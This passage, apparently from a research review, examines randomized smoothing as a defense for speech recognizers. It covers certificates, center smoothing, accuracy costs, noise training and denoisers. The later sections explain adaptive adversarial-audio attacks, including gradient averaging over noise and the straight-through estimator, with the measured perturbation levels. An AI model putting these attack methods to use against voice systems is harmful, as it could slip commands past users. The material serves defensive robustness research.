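The remaining share is 1 minus this value, and summing it over all j gives an upper limit on the average number of errors. In the example, the average is 2 errors without an attack. A perturbation of length σ (62 dB) can raise it to at most 3.4 errors, or a WER of 17%, and one of length 2σ (56 dB) can raise it to at most 5.1 errors, or 25%. Testing this on a real recognizer would require capping the number of errors counted per transcript, since no finite sample can rule out a very rare, very long transcript.

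### What the certificate leaves open

Olivier and Raj's proof of Proposition 3 covers a single noisy pass, which will be close to the reference sentence more than half of the time. The user sees the result of a vote over many passes, which can be very different. Olivier and Raj summarize the proposition by writing that "the model predicts" the reference sentence within the tolerance, which is easy to misread as a promise about the voted transcript.

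Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation inside the certified radius to the recording of the 20-word sentence, and 51% of the passes stay within four errors of the reference while the other 49% all produce a 20-word sentence chosen by the attacker. The certificate still holds, but if each pass in the first group has four errors, spread evenly across the sentence, each correct word appears in about 80% of that group, or 41% of all passes. The attacker's word therefore wins ROVER's vote wherever the two sentences differ.

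The certificate also describes stability, not correctness. The reference is the system's own output, which may contain mistakes. If the reference has three errors and the tolerance is four, a noisy transcript within the tolerance can have up to seven errors. If the noise is so loud that nearly every transcript is empty, the reference is empty too, and the certificate has a large radius. As with labels, the recording may already contain an attack when it arrives, and the reference may then be the attacker's sentence.

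The tolerance also does not specify which words may change. If the speaker says "do not open the garage before ten", a tolerance of one error allows the recognizer to drop "not" and reverse the command.

### From one noisy pass to the final transcript

A short argument connects the certificate to the final output. Let d again be the edit distance between two transcripts. Suppose that more than half of the attacked recording's noisy transcripts are within k errors of the reference s. Suppose also that the system's final transcript for this recording is c, and that at least half of the noisy transcripts are within r errors of c. The two groups together make up more than 100% of the passes, so they must have at least one transcript t in common. The distance between the two sentences is therefore limited:

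d(s, c) ≤ d(s, t) + d(t, c) ≤ k + r

If k and r are both 2, for example, the attack can change the final transcript by at most four words. The limit is useless for ROVER in the example where the attacker controls 49% of the passes, because only those passes are close to the attacker's sentence, and r has to be large to include half of all passes. This suggests a better rule, which is to output a transcript with a small r.

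The argument depends on two properties of edit distance. It is symmetric, since an insertion in one direction is a deletion in the other. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two sentences is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

WER is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality, because it divides by the length of the reference sentence. Measured against "stop", the transcript "stop here for now" has a WER of 300%. If the two are swapped, the WER is 75%. The WER of "stop here for now" against "stop here" is 100%, and so is the WER of "stop here" against "stop". These add up to 200%, which is less than the direct 300% and so violates the triangle inequality. Using the larger of the two possible WERs for each pair would restore symmetry, but this example would still violate the triangle inequality.

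The problem does not arise in Proposition 1 because the reference never changes. To compare two final transcripts, the defender can count the word errors between them and then divide by a fixed length.

### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) generalizes this idea to any model with a distance defined between its outputs, which can be images, sets or text. The smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. For transcripts, a ball is the set of all sentences within a given edit distance of its center. Outputs far from the majority have no influence on the result.

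To get a guarantee for a recording x, the defender first chooses ρ, the size of the largest perturbation to cover. Let R be a radius such that, for every recording within ρ of x, more than half of its noisy outputs lie within R of the smoothed output for x. Then no perturbation of size ρ or less can move the smoothed output by more than 2R.

The proof uses overlapping majorities again. The ball of radius R around the original output contains a majority of the attacked recording's noisy outputs. The smallest ball that contains at least half of these outputs therefore has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share an output, so their centers are at most 2R apart.

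The defender can find R without trying any attacks. The bound for labels implies that if a ball contains more than a fraction Φ(ρ/σ) of the noisy outputs for x, it will still contain more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of x up to size ρ. That fraction is 84% for ρ = σ and 98% for ρ = 2σ.

In practice, the method estimates everything from samples. For speech, it would work like this:

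1. Transcribe n noisy copies and choose the transcript with the smallest median distance to the others.
2. Transcribe n new copies and check that close to half of them are in the ball around this transcript. If not, abstain.
3. Transcribe m more copies and measure the distance of each transcript from the chosen one.
4. Find the distance R̂ that covers the required share of these transcripts, plus a margin for sampling error. Return the chosen transcript and the limit 3R̂.

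The limit is 3R̂ instead of 2R because step 1 chooses the center only from transcripts that occurred. Finding the true center can be extremely slow, since the problem is NP-complete for some distances. Any two outputs in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r centered on one of them covers the rest.

Step 1 also requires comparing about 50 million pairs for a sample of 10,000 transcripts. Kumar and Goldstein give a faster version that compares only about 30 candidate centers with the full sample. At least half of all outputs lie in the best ball, so the chance that all 30 candidates fall outside it is less than one in a billion.

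The limits grow quickly in the 20-word example. The calculations assume the correct sentence is the center and use Kumar and Goldstein's main settings for the sampled version, with a million copies in step 3.

| Perturbation | SNR | Limit for most single passes | Final output, exact center (2R) | Final output, sampled center (3R̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 68 dB | 3 errors | 6 errors | 9 errors |
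| σ | 62 dB | 3 errors | 6 errors | 12 errors |
| 2σ | 56 dB | 5 errors | 10 errors | 15 errors |

Olivier and Raj suggested that center smoothing might give a tighter limit than their own method, but left the question open. In this example, center smoothing's limit is two to four times looser because it covers the final transcript and not only a single pass.

A guarantee of at most 12 errors in 20 words rules out some targeted attacks, even though that many errors would make a caption useless. The sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com" is at least 19 errors away from any 20-word sentence that shares only the word "to" with it, so a perturbation covered by the guarantee can't make it the final transcript. The guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that only needs to remove the word "not".

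Kumar and Goldstein mention speech recognition as a motivation, but they tested the method only on image models. In one experiment, a face detector drew boxes around faces in photographs. With perturbations of length 2σ, the method guaranteed that the box for an attacked photograph would overlap the original box by at least 80%. It used 5,000 copies to choose the box and 10,000 to compute the guarantee.

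They also certified an image generator and several networks that compress or reconstruct small images. In each experiment, the smoothed output stayed much closer to the ordinary output than the guarantee required. Most of the networks were trained on noisy data, and both the outputs and the guarantees got worse without this training.

The face detector's boxes probably vary much less under noise than transcripts do, so we can't tell from these results how tight the limits would be for speech. No one seems to have published a test of center smoothing on a speech recognizer.

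### Certifying what a transcript contains

The yes-or-no question can be about the transcript's content instead of its number of errors. For a door lock, the question might be whether the transcript contains "unlock the door", and for a video platform, whether it contains any word from a list of slurs. The theorem holds for any yes-or-no question, so the radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy transcripts with the majority answer.

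For these questions, the certificate covers the final output, not just a single pass, as long as the system acts on the vote itself. It covers the lock's decision if the lock opens when most of the noisy transcripts contain the command, but not if the lock combines the transcripts with ROVER and searches the result.

It is usually easier to certify that a command is absent than that it is present. If each word is right with probability 0.9, a three-word command is transcribed correctly in 73% of passes, which gives a radius of 0.61σ. Noise rarely produces a command that nobody spoke. If the command appears in none of 10,000 passes, the radius is 3.2σ, the largest that this number of passes allows. This asymmetry suits a door lock, where opening for an attacker is worse than ignoring the owner, but not the video platform, where an attacker may want to hide a slur that is present.

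Shamsaie and Modarressi have computed the closest thing to such a certificate, for a spoken-dialogue model that answers speech with speech. A separate language model classified each reply as one of nine intents, and the certificate covers this classification. They certified 47.0% of the classifications at a radius of 0.5.

That radius measures changes to the model's internal representation of the sound. To convert it to a radius for the waveform, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much the encoder amplifies small changes. The median was 2.4, but they used the 95th percentile, 3.7. Some perturbations may be amplified more than that, so they describe the waveform radius as heuristic, and only the radius for the internal representation is guaranteed.

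### Certifying many properties at once

A defender may want to certify several properties, such as every important phrase in a sentence. The defender can use the same noisy transcripts for all of them, but each certificate has a chance of being wrong. With 20 certificates at a failure rate of 0.001 each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 2%.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, faced this problem with image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel in an image. Voting on whole labelings fails for the same reason as voting on whole sentences, because changing one pixel's label creates a different output. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius also works badly, since one unstable pixel can ruin the result for the whole image.

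Their solution is to abstain on unstable pixels and certify only those whose most common label has a probability above a threshold τ. All certified pixels get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). They also correct the statistical test for the number of pixels. The method reached a certified pixel accuracy of up to 88% on street scenes and 55% on a more varied set of photographs.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the allowed failure rate by the number of certificates. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also uses it. For 20 properties and 10,000 noisy copies that all agree, the correction lowers the largest radius from 3.20σ to 3.09σ, and recovering the original radius would take 43% more copies. For a million pixels, the radius would fall to 2.87σ. The correction therefore lowers the radius only slightly for a sentence, though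 Fischer and colleagues warn that it takes a great deal of computation for images when many pixels are close to the threshold.

The same approach could work for transcripts. The defender would use a first batch of noisy transcripts to list the phrases that occur often, and a second batch to test which of them occur in more than 90% of the passes. Each phrase that passed the test would remain in a majority of the transcripts under any perturbation shorter than 1.28σ. Unlike Proposition 1 and center smoothing, this would show which parts of the sentence are stable.

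A pixel has a fixed position, but an inserted word shifts every word after it, so asking whether a phrase occurs anywhere in the transcript is safer than asking whether the fifth word is "door". Certificates for separate phrases also don't combine automatically. After an attack, "unlock" and "front door" could each be in 51% of the transcripts but occur together in only 2%. If a command needs both, the defender has to certify the combination as a single property.

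### Is the computation affordable now?

Olivier and Raj stated their propositions but did not compute any certificates. They estimated that a useful certificate would need tens of thousands of passes per recording, which was too slow on their single NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. Kumar and Goldstein needed one to three minutes per example on the same type of card, but their image models were much faster to run than a speech recognizer. Olivier and Raj hoped that faster recognizers would make certification practical.

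Such recognizers now exist. Srivastav and colleagues measured how many seconds of audio each model can transcribe per second on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center graphics card. The figure was 146 for Whisper Large v3, 3,390 for NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 and 6,400 for NVIDIA's FastConformer CTC Large. Parakeet also had a lower average WER than Whisper on ordinary speech, 6.05% compared with 7.44%. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports nearly the same speed, 3,333, for a version of Parakeet that handles 25 languages.

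The next table shows how long it would take to certify one ten-second recording at these speeds. The radius is for the 20-word example with four errors allowed.

| Noisy copies | Radius | FastConformer CTC | Parakeet TDT | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08σ | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 7 s |
| 1,000 | 1.50σ | 1.6 s | 3 s | 68 s |
| 10,000 | 1.65σ | 16 s | 30 s | 11 min |
| 100,000 | 1.69σ | 2.6 min | 5 min | 1.9 h |

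The first hundred copies provide most of the radius. Increasing the number to 10,000 raises the certified perturbation by less than 4 dB. Tens of thousands of copies are worthwhile only when nearly every transcript is within the tolerance, because only then does the number of copies limit the radius.

These speeds apply when the graphics card processes many recordings together. *NLE* (2026) reports that a CTC model transcribed 2,584 seconds of audio per second in batches of 96, but 760 when it handled one recording at a time. For a model that produces one token at a time, the speeds were 430 and 12, respectively. Certification can process the noisy copies in batches because they are all available at once and have the same length.

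The standard LibriSpeech test set of clean recordings contains 5.4 hours of speech. Certifying all of it with 10,000 copies per recording would take Parakeet about 16 hours on one A100 and Whisper about 15 days. Center smoothing with a million copies would take Parakeet about 50 minutes for a single ten-second recording, so it would be practical only for a small sample of the recordings.

Better statistics can further reduce the number of copies needed. Defenders usually choose this number in advance, often 100,000. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten copies may be enough to show that an input can't be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. With an ordinary confidence bound, the defender can't keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, because every check is another chance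 to be wrong.

Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every sample and limit the chance that any of them is wrong. One version updates the interval only after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... samples and splits the allowed failure rate among the updates. Another sets up a betting game for each possible value of p that would be fair if that value were correct, and rejects the value once a bettor would have won too much money.

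On small photographs, the betting version needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, and 2,130 at a radius of 2. At Parakeet's speed, 2,130 copies of a ten-second recording would take about six seconds. The reduction in samples depends on testing only whether the radius reaches a chosen value. Estimating p itself to within 0.01 still took about 200,000 samples.

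These methods make it practical for researchers to certify a test set, and a live system could compute a rough certificate from 100 copies. However, the calculations don't measure how well the fast recognizers work in strong Gaussian noise, and the published error rates are for ordinary recordings. If noisy transcripts vary more than in the example, the radius will be smaller or there will be no certificate.

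Nobody seems to have published a certified word error rate for a speech recognizer since 2021. In June 2026, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues still cited only Olivier and Raj for certified speech recognition. Shamsaie and Modarressi write that Olivier and Raj's 2021 paper certified transcripts, but it contains only the propositions and the algorithm. In 2021, the computation required was a good explanation for the lack of certified results, but it no longer is. A better explanation may be that the guarantee is so small. Even if it allowed four errors in 20 words, it would cover only perturbations at about 57 dB, which are far quieter than the attacks the defense is meant to stop.

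## What does the noise cost on ordinary speech, and how can the cost be lowered?

The defense adds noise to every recording, so it also causes errors when nobody is attacking. Olivier and Raj describe smoothing as replacing the problem of resisting attacks with the problem of recognizing speech in white noise, because a recognizer that can cope with that noise becomes harder to attack. The number of errors the defense adds therefore depends mostly on how well the recognizer works in the noise.

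Speech recognizers typically lose more accuracy than classifiers to the same amount of Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues' image classifier still labeled 57% of photographs correctly when the noise was about as strong as the picture (σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). An ordinary DeepSpeech2 model gets about a quarter of the words wrong when the noise has between a seventh and a third of the amplitude of the speech. The image classifier had the advantage of training on noisy photographs, but that explains only part of the difference.

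An image classifier can use thousands of pixels to identify a hummingbird, but a speech recognizer has to choose a new word every few tenths of a second, and the choice can depend on one short, quiet consonant, as with "fin" and "thin". If the consonant is 20 dB quieter than the recording's average level, noise at an SNR of 12 dB is 8 dB louder than the consonant.

Most of the experiments use σ = 0.01 or 0.02. Olivier and Raj give SNR ranges of 10 to 14 dB for σ = 0.01 and 7 to 11 dB for σ = 0.02. These ranges are slightly inconsistent, because they differ by only 3 dB and doubling σ always lowers the SNR by 6 dB. Wider ranges of about 10 to 17 dB at σ = 0.01 and 4 to 11 dB at σ = 0.02 would be consistent with both.

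### The price of a single noisy pass

Żelasko and colleagues measured the cost on DeepSpeech2 and on a Transformer encoder-decoder built with the Espresso toolkit. They trained both on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and tested them on 100 recordings, transcribing each once with added noise at σ = 0.01, without a vote. In some experiments they also trained the recognizer on noisy speech, drawing a random σ between 0 and 0.3 for the training recordings. The last two columns are for the imperceptible attack.

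| Recognizer | Noise | WER, no attack | WER under attack | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 | None | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech2 | At test time | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| DeepSpeech2 | In training | 13.2% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSpeech2 | Both | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Espresso | None | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso | At test time | 11.9% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
| Espresso | In training | 5.6% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
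| Espresso | Both | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |

Without noise training, the defense nearly doubled DeepSpeech2's errors on ordinary speech and nearly tripled Espresso's. The usable range of noise is narrow. At σ = 0.001 the noise had little effect on either system, and at σ = 0.1 it raised the WER of both to 70% or more.

The noise that caused this loss of accuracy protected DeepSpeech2 well, and the attacker's sentence mostly disappeared from the transcript. With Espresso, most of the attacker's words still appeared in the transcript. Neither system recovered the words that were spoken, so at best the user got gibberish instead of the attacker's command.

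The difference between the two systems may come mostly from how the attack was tuned rather than from their designs. Żelasko and colleagues tuned it separately for each system, and at the start of the search they allowed a peak perturbation of 0.01 on DeepSpeech2 and 0.75 on Espresso. Noise at σ = 0.01 is comparable to the first limit and far below the second. Olivier and Raj also point out that these attacks were not adaptive. The attacker never averaged gradients over the noise, so the target WERs probably overstate the protection on both systems.

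Whether adding noise at test time helps against PGD depends on how much the attack can change each sample. With a limit of 0.001 on that change, the noise lowered DeepSpeech2's WER under attack from 46.4% to 31.3%. With a limit of 0.0001, about three steps on the 16-bit scale, it raised the WER from 15.2% to 21.2%, because the noise did more damage than the attack. With a limit of 0.01, the WER was above 90% with or without the noise.

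Żelasko and colleagues recovered many of the spoken words only by adding a second defense, a vocoder (audio generator) called waveGAN. Espresso with noise training and the vocoder had a WER of 5.2% on ordinary speech and 15.8% under the imperceptible attack. Adding noise at test time as well raised these to 6.6% and 18.3%. The recovery also depended on the attacker ignoring the vocoder. When the attack on DeepSpeech2 computed gradients through the vocoder, the WER against the spoken words rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, although the system still didn't output the attacker's sentence.

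### Training the recognizer on noisy speech

Training the recognizer on noisy speech is the most effective way to reduce the accuracy lost on ordinary speech. Olivier and Raj took a DeepSpeech2 model trained on clean speech and fine-tuned it for one pass through the training data, adding Gaussian noise at the same σ as the defense. This gave similar or better results than training on noise from the beginning, and took much less time. Their alternative, signal enhancement, filters the recording after adding the noise and leaves the recognizer unchanged.

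The table shows the WER for a single noisy pass on the full LibriSpeech test set of clean recordings. Without noise, the WER was 9.7% for DeepSpeech2 and 5.7% for the Transformer.

| Recognizer | Remedy | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 | None | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2 | Fine-tuning on noise | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2 | Enhancement | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2 | Both | 12% | 18% |
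| Transformer | None | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer | Enhancement | 9.1% | 19% |

At σ = 0.02, fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the errors. Voting over 16 passes with ROVER lowered the WER further, to 12%. At σ = 0.01, fine-tuning and voting together gave a WER of 9%, so the noise no longer measurably increased errors on this test set.

In both studies, noise still raised WER by fairly similar amounts after noise training, even though the models were trained differently. Both studies attacked the first 100 recordings of the same test set. On those recordings, a noise-trained DeepSpeech2 with one noisy pass at σ = 0.01 had a WER 3 to 4 points higher than the undefended model. Without noise training, the increase was 10 points for Żelasko and colleagues and 26 for Olivier and Raj, so two models of the same design can differ greatly in how well they tolerate noise by default.

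Fine-tuning also made the recognizer less accurate on clean audio. On the same 100 recordings, Olivier and Raj's fine-tuned models had a WER of 12% to 13% without added noise, compared with 8% for the original model. An operator who wanted to turn off the defense for trusted recordings would do better to keep a copy of the original model.

Large recognizers may need less of this treatment, because their training data already contains many noisy recordings. Olivier and Raj later found that the WER of Whisper's base model rose from 3.4% to 9.6% at σ = 0.02 without fine-tuning. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared many recognizers in white noise by their rise in WER, adjusted for how badly the noise damaged the sound. The adjusted rise was 1.6 for a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet, 2.9 for Whisper large-v2, and 26.0 for the large version of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model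 that Meta first trained on unlabeled speech.

### Does noise training stop attacks by itself?

A recognizer that copes well with noise can still be easy to attack. Shah and colleagues also ran PGD on each model, with a separate perturbation for every recording and no defense, and the models that tolerated noise better did worse. The average WER rose by 69 points for the Parakeet model, 54 for Whisper large-v2 and 31 for wav2vec 2.0. A noise-tolerant model loses less accuracy when the defense is used, but the defender still has to add the noise.

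Training with noise seems to help a little even when the defender adds none at test time. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four recognizer designs in three ways: on plain speech, on speech played at slightly different speeds, and on speech with speed changes, background noise and echo. They then tried to compute 300 Carlini-Wagner perturbations against each model. The SNR in the table is an average over short frames.

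| Recognizer | Attack success, plain training | Attack success, noise training | SNR, plain training | SNR, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder 1 | 88.3% | 74.0% | 9.3 dB | 6.7 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder 2 | 98.3% | 96.0% | 19.4 dB | 15.9 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 18.5 dB | 18.3 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 28.9 dB | 27.6 dB |

Noise training clearly improved robustness only for the two recurrent models, where the attacker needed perturbations about 3 dB louder. At least 74% of the attacks on those models still succeeded. On ordinary speech, the WER changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction, so the small benefit came with almost no loss of accuracy. Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training.

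The benefit may come from more varied training data rather than from the noise itself. For wav2vec 2.0, training with speed changes alone forced the attacker to make perturbations 4.5 dB louder, a bigger effect than noise had on any of the four models. The study also used recorded background noise, not Gaussian noise.

Training on Gaussian noise may give more protection. In Olivier and Raj's tests, fine-tuning DeepSpeech2 on noise with σ = 0.01, without adding noise at test time, lowered the SNR at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded from 27 to 19 dB, but the attack still produced its target sentence exactly.

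### Filtering the noise out again

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, suitable training data and retraining whenever the defender changes σ. Enhancement requires none of these, so Olivier and Raj call the version of their defense that uses it "off-the-shelf".

They got the best results from a filter that Scalart and Filho published in 1996. For every frequency and moment, the filter estimates ξ, the ratio of the power of the speech to the power of the noise, and multiplies the amplitude by

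G = ξ / (1 + ξ)

The filter keeps 90% of the amplitude where the speech has nine times the power of the noise, but only 10% where the noise has nine times the power of the speech. It therefore removes most of any consonant that is much quieter than the noise.

Enhancement lowers the WER less than fine-tuning, and combining the two gives no improvement, probably because the filter can remove traces of speech along with the noise and can't add any information about the words. A recognizer trained on noise can learn to discount it while still using faint traces of a consonant and the words around it. If the filter removes those traces, the recognizer has less to work with. Olivier and Raj trained the combined model on filtered speech, so unfamiliar sound doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

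With 16 votes, the off-the-shelf defense gave DeepSpeech2 a WER of 14% at σ = 0.01 and 26% at σ = 0.02, compared with 9% and 12% for the trained defense. The Transformer's WER with the off-the-shelf defense was much lower, at 8.1% and 15%. An operator who can't retrain a recognizer may therefore gain more by choosing a better one than by improving the filter. The filter runs after the noise is added, so the guarantee of randomized smoothing still holds.

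### Neural denoisers can make things worse

Olivier and Raj tried removing the noise with a neural network, SEGAN, but it did worse than the 1996 filter. They think this is because SEGAN was trained on realistic background noise instead of Gaussian noise. A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise had worked for smoothed image classifiers, but they weren't sure that one would beat the simple filter for speech.

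More recently, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested the denoiser MetricGAN+ in front of four recognizers, using 500 English recordings of mock medical consultations in India. They tested each recognizer on the original recordings and with nine kinds and levels of added noise. Denoising raised the WER in all 40 cases, most of all with Gaussian noise. The table shows the WER at an amplitude of 0.017, which is close to the higher level in Olivier and Raj's experiments, although the SNR also depends on how loud the recordings were.

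| Recognizer | Noisy speech | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 7.7% | 22.5% |

Chondhekar and colleagues suggest two reasons why denoising can make transcripts less accurate. Recognizers trained on large amounts of noisy speech may already handle noise internally, and the denoiser may leave artifacts that listeners don't notice but recognizers do. The denoiser is trained to improve perceived sound quality, not transcript accuracy. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports the same problem with a newer model, SAM-Audio, which made noisy Bengali and English speech cleaner but Whisper's transcripts less accurate.

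These findings suggest that enhancement becomes less useful as recognizers get better at handling noise. Olivier and Raj also found it less useful when they added it to their fine-tuned model. The findings don't contradict the benefit Olivier and Raj measured with a recognizer trained only on clean speech, since they used a different filter.

Applying a denoiser selectively may avoid some of the harm. *DENOASR* (Rai, 2024) denoised only recordings whose estimated intelligibility was below a threshold. This narrowed the difference in WER between men and women without worsening overall results. The experiments didn't include a defense that adds noise to every recording.

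A neural denoiser also gives the attacker another target. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four denoisers, including Demucs, one of the two that Rai used. They kept each perturbation at least 12 dB below the masking threshold and used gradients to make the denoiser's output as unintelligible as possible. The attack worked even on recordings with almost no background noise. Full-SubNet+ resisted better than the other models, but only because its gradients grew so large that the calculation became unstable. Other attacks could probably avoid that problem.

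Schwarzer and colleagues checked the results for the other three models in a listening test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers. The listeners could transcribe much of the attacked recordings before denoising and almost nothing afterward. When asked to tell attacked recordings from untouched ones, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Adding Gaussian noise before the denoiser, as the off-the-shelf defense does, gave some protection, but only when the noise was loud enough to degrade the denoiser's normal output. The attack also wasn't adapted to the noise. Replacing the simple filter with a neural denoiser could therefore introduce a weakness that the noise doesn't reliably protect against. Schwarzer and colleagues measured the quality of the denoised sound but didn't test the combination of noise, denoiser, recognizer and vote.

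### Who bears the cost?

The WERs for the defense come almost entirely from LibriSpeech, which consists of people reading books aloud in good recording conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how much more smoothing raises the WER for some speakers, rooms or words than for others, but related experiments suggest there are large differences that the average doesn't show.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, added recorded noise to speech in several accents. In Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recognizer with a large language model as its decoder, noise at 10 dB raised the WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% but lowered it for Canadian accents from 4.6% to 3.9%. On clean audio, this recognizer's accuracy had been the most even across accents, so a recognizer that is fair without the defense may not be fair with it.

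In a noisy room, the recording already contains noise before the defender adds any. If the room noise and the defense's noise would each give a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB alone, together they give about 7 dB, and the recognizer also has to handle echo and other voices. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties from distant microphones, Shah and colleagues found an adjusted rise in WER of 40.9 for Whisper large-v2, compared with 2.9 for white noise. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that accents, emotional speech, background noise and conversation cause failures that tests on clean speech miss.

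Added noise is also likely to hurt recognition of rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that, even without added noise, one recognizer missed 1.5% of common words in LibriSpeech and 32.9% of very rare ones. For about half of the words it missed, at least one of two other recognizers got the word right from the same recording, though they may sometimes have guessed from context. Noise makes a recognizer depend more on context, which helps least with unusual names and drug names.

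There is also a theoretical reason to expect uneven losses in accuracy. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing shrinks a classifier's decision regions, which lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others, and that noise training doesn't necessarily correct this. Their result concerns single labels, but a word-by-word vote could similarly replace a rare word with a common one that sounds like it. One such replacement in a 20-word sentence adds only 5 percentage points to the sentence's WER, even if the lost word is the name of a medicine.

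## What happens when the attacker knows about the noise?

An attacker who knows the distribution of the noise can look for a perturbation that works against most samples of it. The attacker can't predict the exact noise, because the defense draws new noise for every recording.

Without this kind of attack, which Żelasko and colleagues didn't run, evaluators can make a random defense look much stronger than it is.

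### Noisy gradients

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both use the gradient to decide how to change each audio sample. When the recognizer adds fresh noise, every run gives a different gradient. Part of the gradient is the same from run to run and shows which changes affect the transcript in general. The rest depends on the noise in that run and is useless for the next one. An attack that uses the gradient from only one run at each step may fail even when a perturbation exists that would work on nearly every run.

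The usual correction is expectation over transformation (EOT), which aims at the average loss over the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ L(f(x + δ + η), y) ] = E[ ∇L(f(x + δ + η), y) ]

Here η is the defense's noise, δ the perturbation and E the average over all possible noise. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker draws m samples of noise at each step and uses

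g = (1/m) · [ ∇L(f(x + δ + η₁), y) + … + ∇L(f(x + δ + ηₘ), y) ]

in place of the single gradient. The random part of g shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 16 draws reduce it to a quarter.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each audio sample. Suppose that for one sample the useful part of the gradient is a quarter as large as the standard deviation of the random part. A single gradient has the right sign with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%, which is only a little better than guessing. The average of 16 gradients has the right sign with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the average of 100 with probability Φ(2.5), or 99%. Averaging m gradients at each step makes the attack take m times as much computation.

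### Steps that have no useful gradient

Some defenses include a step that blocks the gradient. MP3 compression and quantization round numbers, and the output of rounding stays constant until the input crosses a threshold, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with the straight-through estimator, which runs the real compression when computing the transcript but assumes it leaves the audio unchanged when computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner explain that single steps are probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps.

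The estimator usually gives a weaker attack than exact gradients would. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner measured the difference in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), using an image classifier that applied random transformations such as blurring and cropping. With exact gradients, the attack reduced accuracy from 87% to 26%. When the attack treated every transformation as if it did nothing, accuracy fell only to 41%. A third version, which used gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, left accuracy at 65%. The original evaluation of this kind of defense had relied on this third version.

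### The first noise-resistant examples

Carlini and Wagner tried both techniques on speech in 2018. Adding random noise to the recording stopped their quietest perturbations from working, even when the noise was too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech. They then used EOT to compute a perturbation that survived noise at −30 dB, but this perturbation was about 10 dB louder than before, or roughly three times the amplitude. They used the straight-through estimator to compute one that survived MP3 compression, and it was about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude.

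The average perturbation on the undefended model was −31 dB on the same scale of peak levels, so the noise was about as loud as the attack it disrupted. The attacker could overcome the noise by tripling the perturbation's amplitude. Carlini and Wagner give only these two approximate figures and no success rate, so they show that such examples exist but not how reliably an attacker can make them.

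### Forcing a sentence on a defended recognizer

Olivier and Raj measured more thoroughly how much harder noise makes the attack. They attacked DeepSpeech2 on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. For every version of the model with random noise, they took the average of 16 gradients at each step of the attack. They also used the straight-through estimator.

The table shows the SNR at which the Carlini-Wagner attack produced its target sentence. The last column converts the SNR difference from the undefended model into amplitude. "Retraining" means fine-tuning on noisy speech, and the votes use ROVER with 16 passes.

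| Defense | σ | WER, no attack | SNR of the attack | Amplitude of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 27 dB | 1 |
| MP3 compression | – | 9% | 16 dB | 3.5 times |
| Retraining only | 0.01 | 12% | 19 dB | 2.5 times |
| Retraining only | 0.02 | 13% | 15 dB | 4.0 times |
| Noise, retraining and vote | 0.01 | 9% | 14 dB | 4.5 times |
| Noise, retraining and vote | 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB | 8.9 times |
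| Noise, enhancement and vote | 0.01 | 20% | 10 dB | 7.1 times |
| Noise, enhancement and vote | 0.02 | 36% | 5 dB | 12.6 times |

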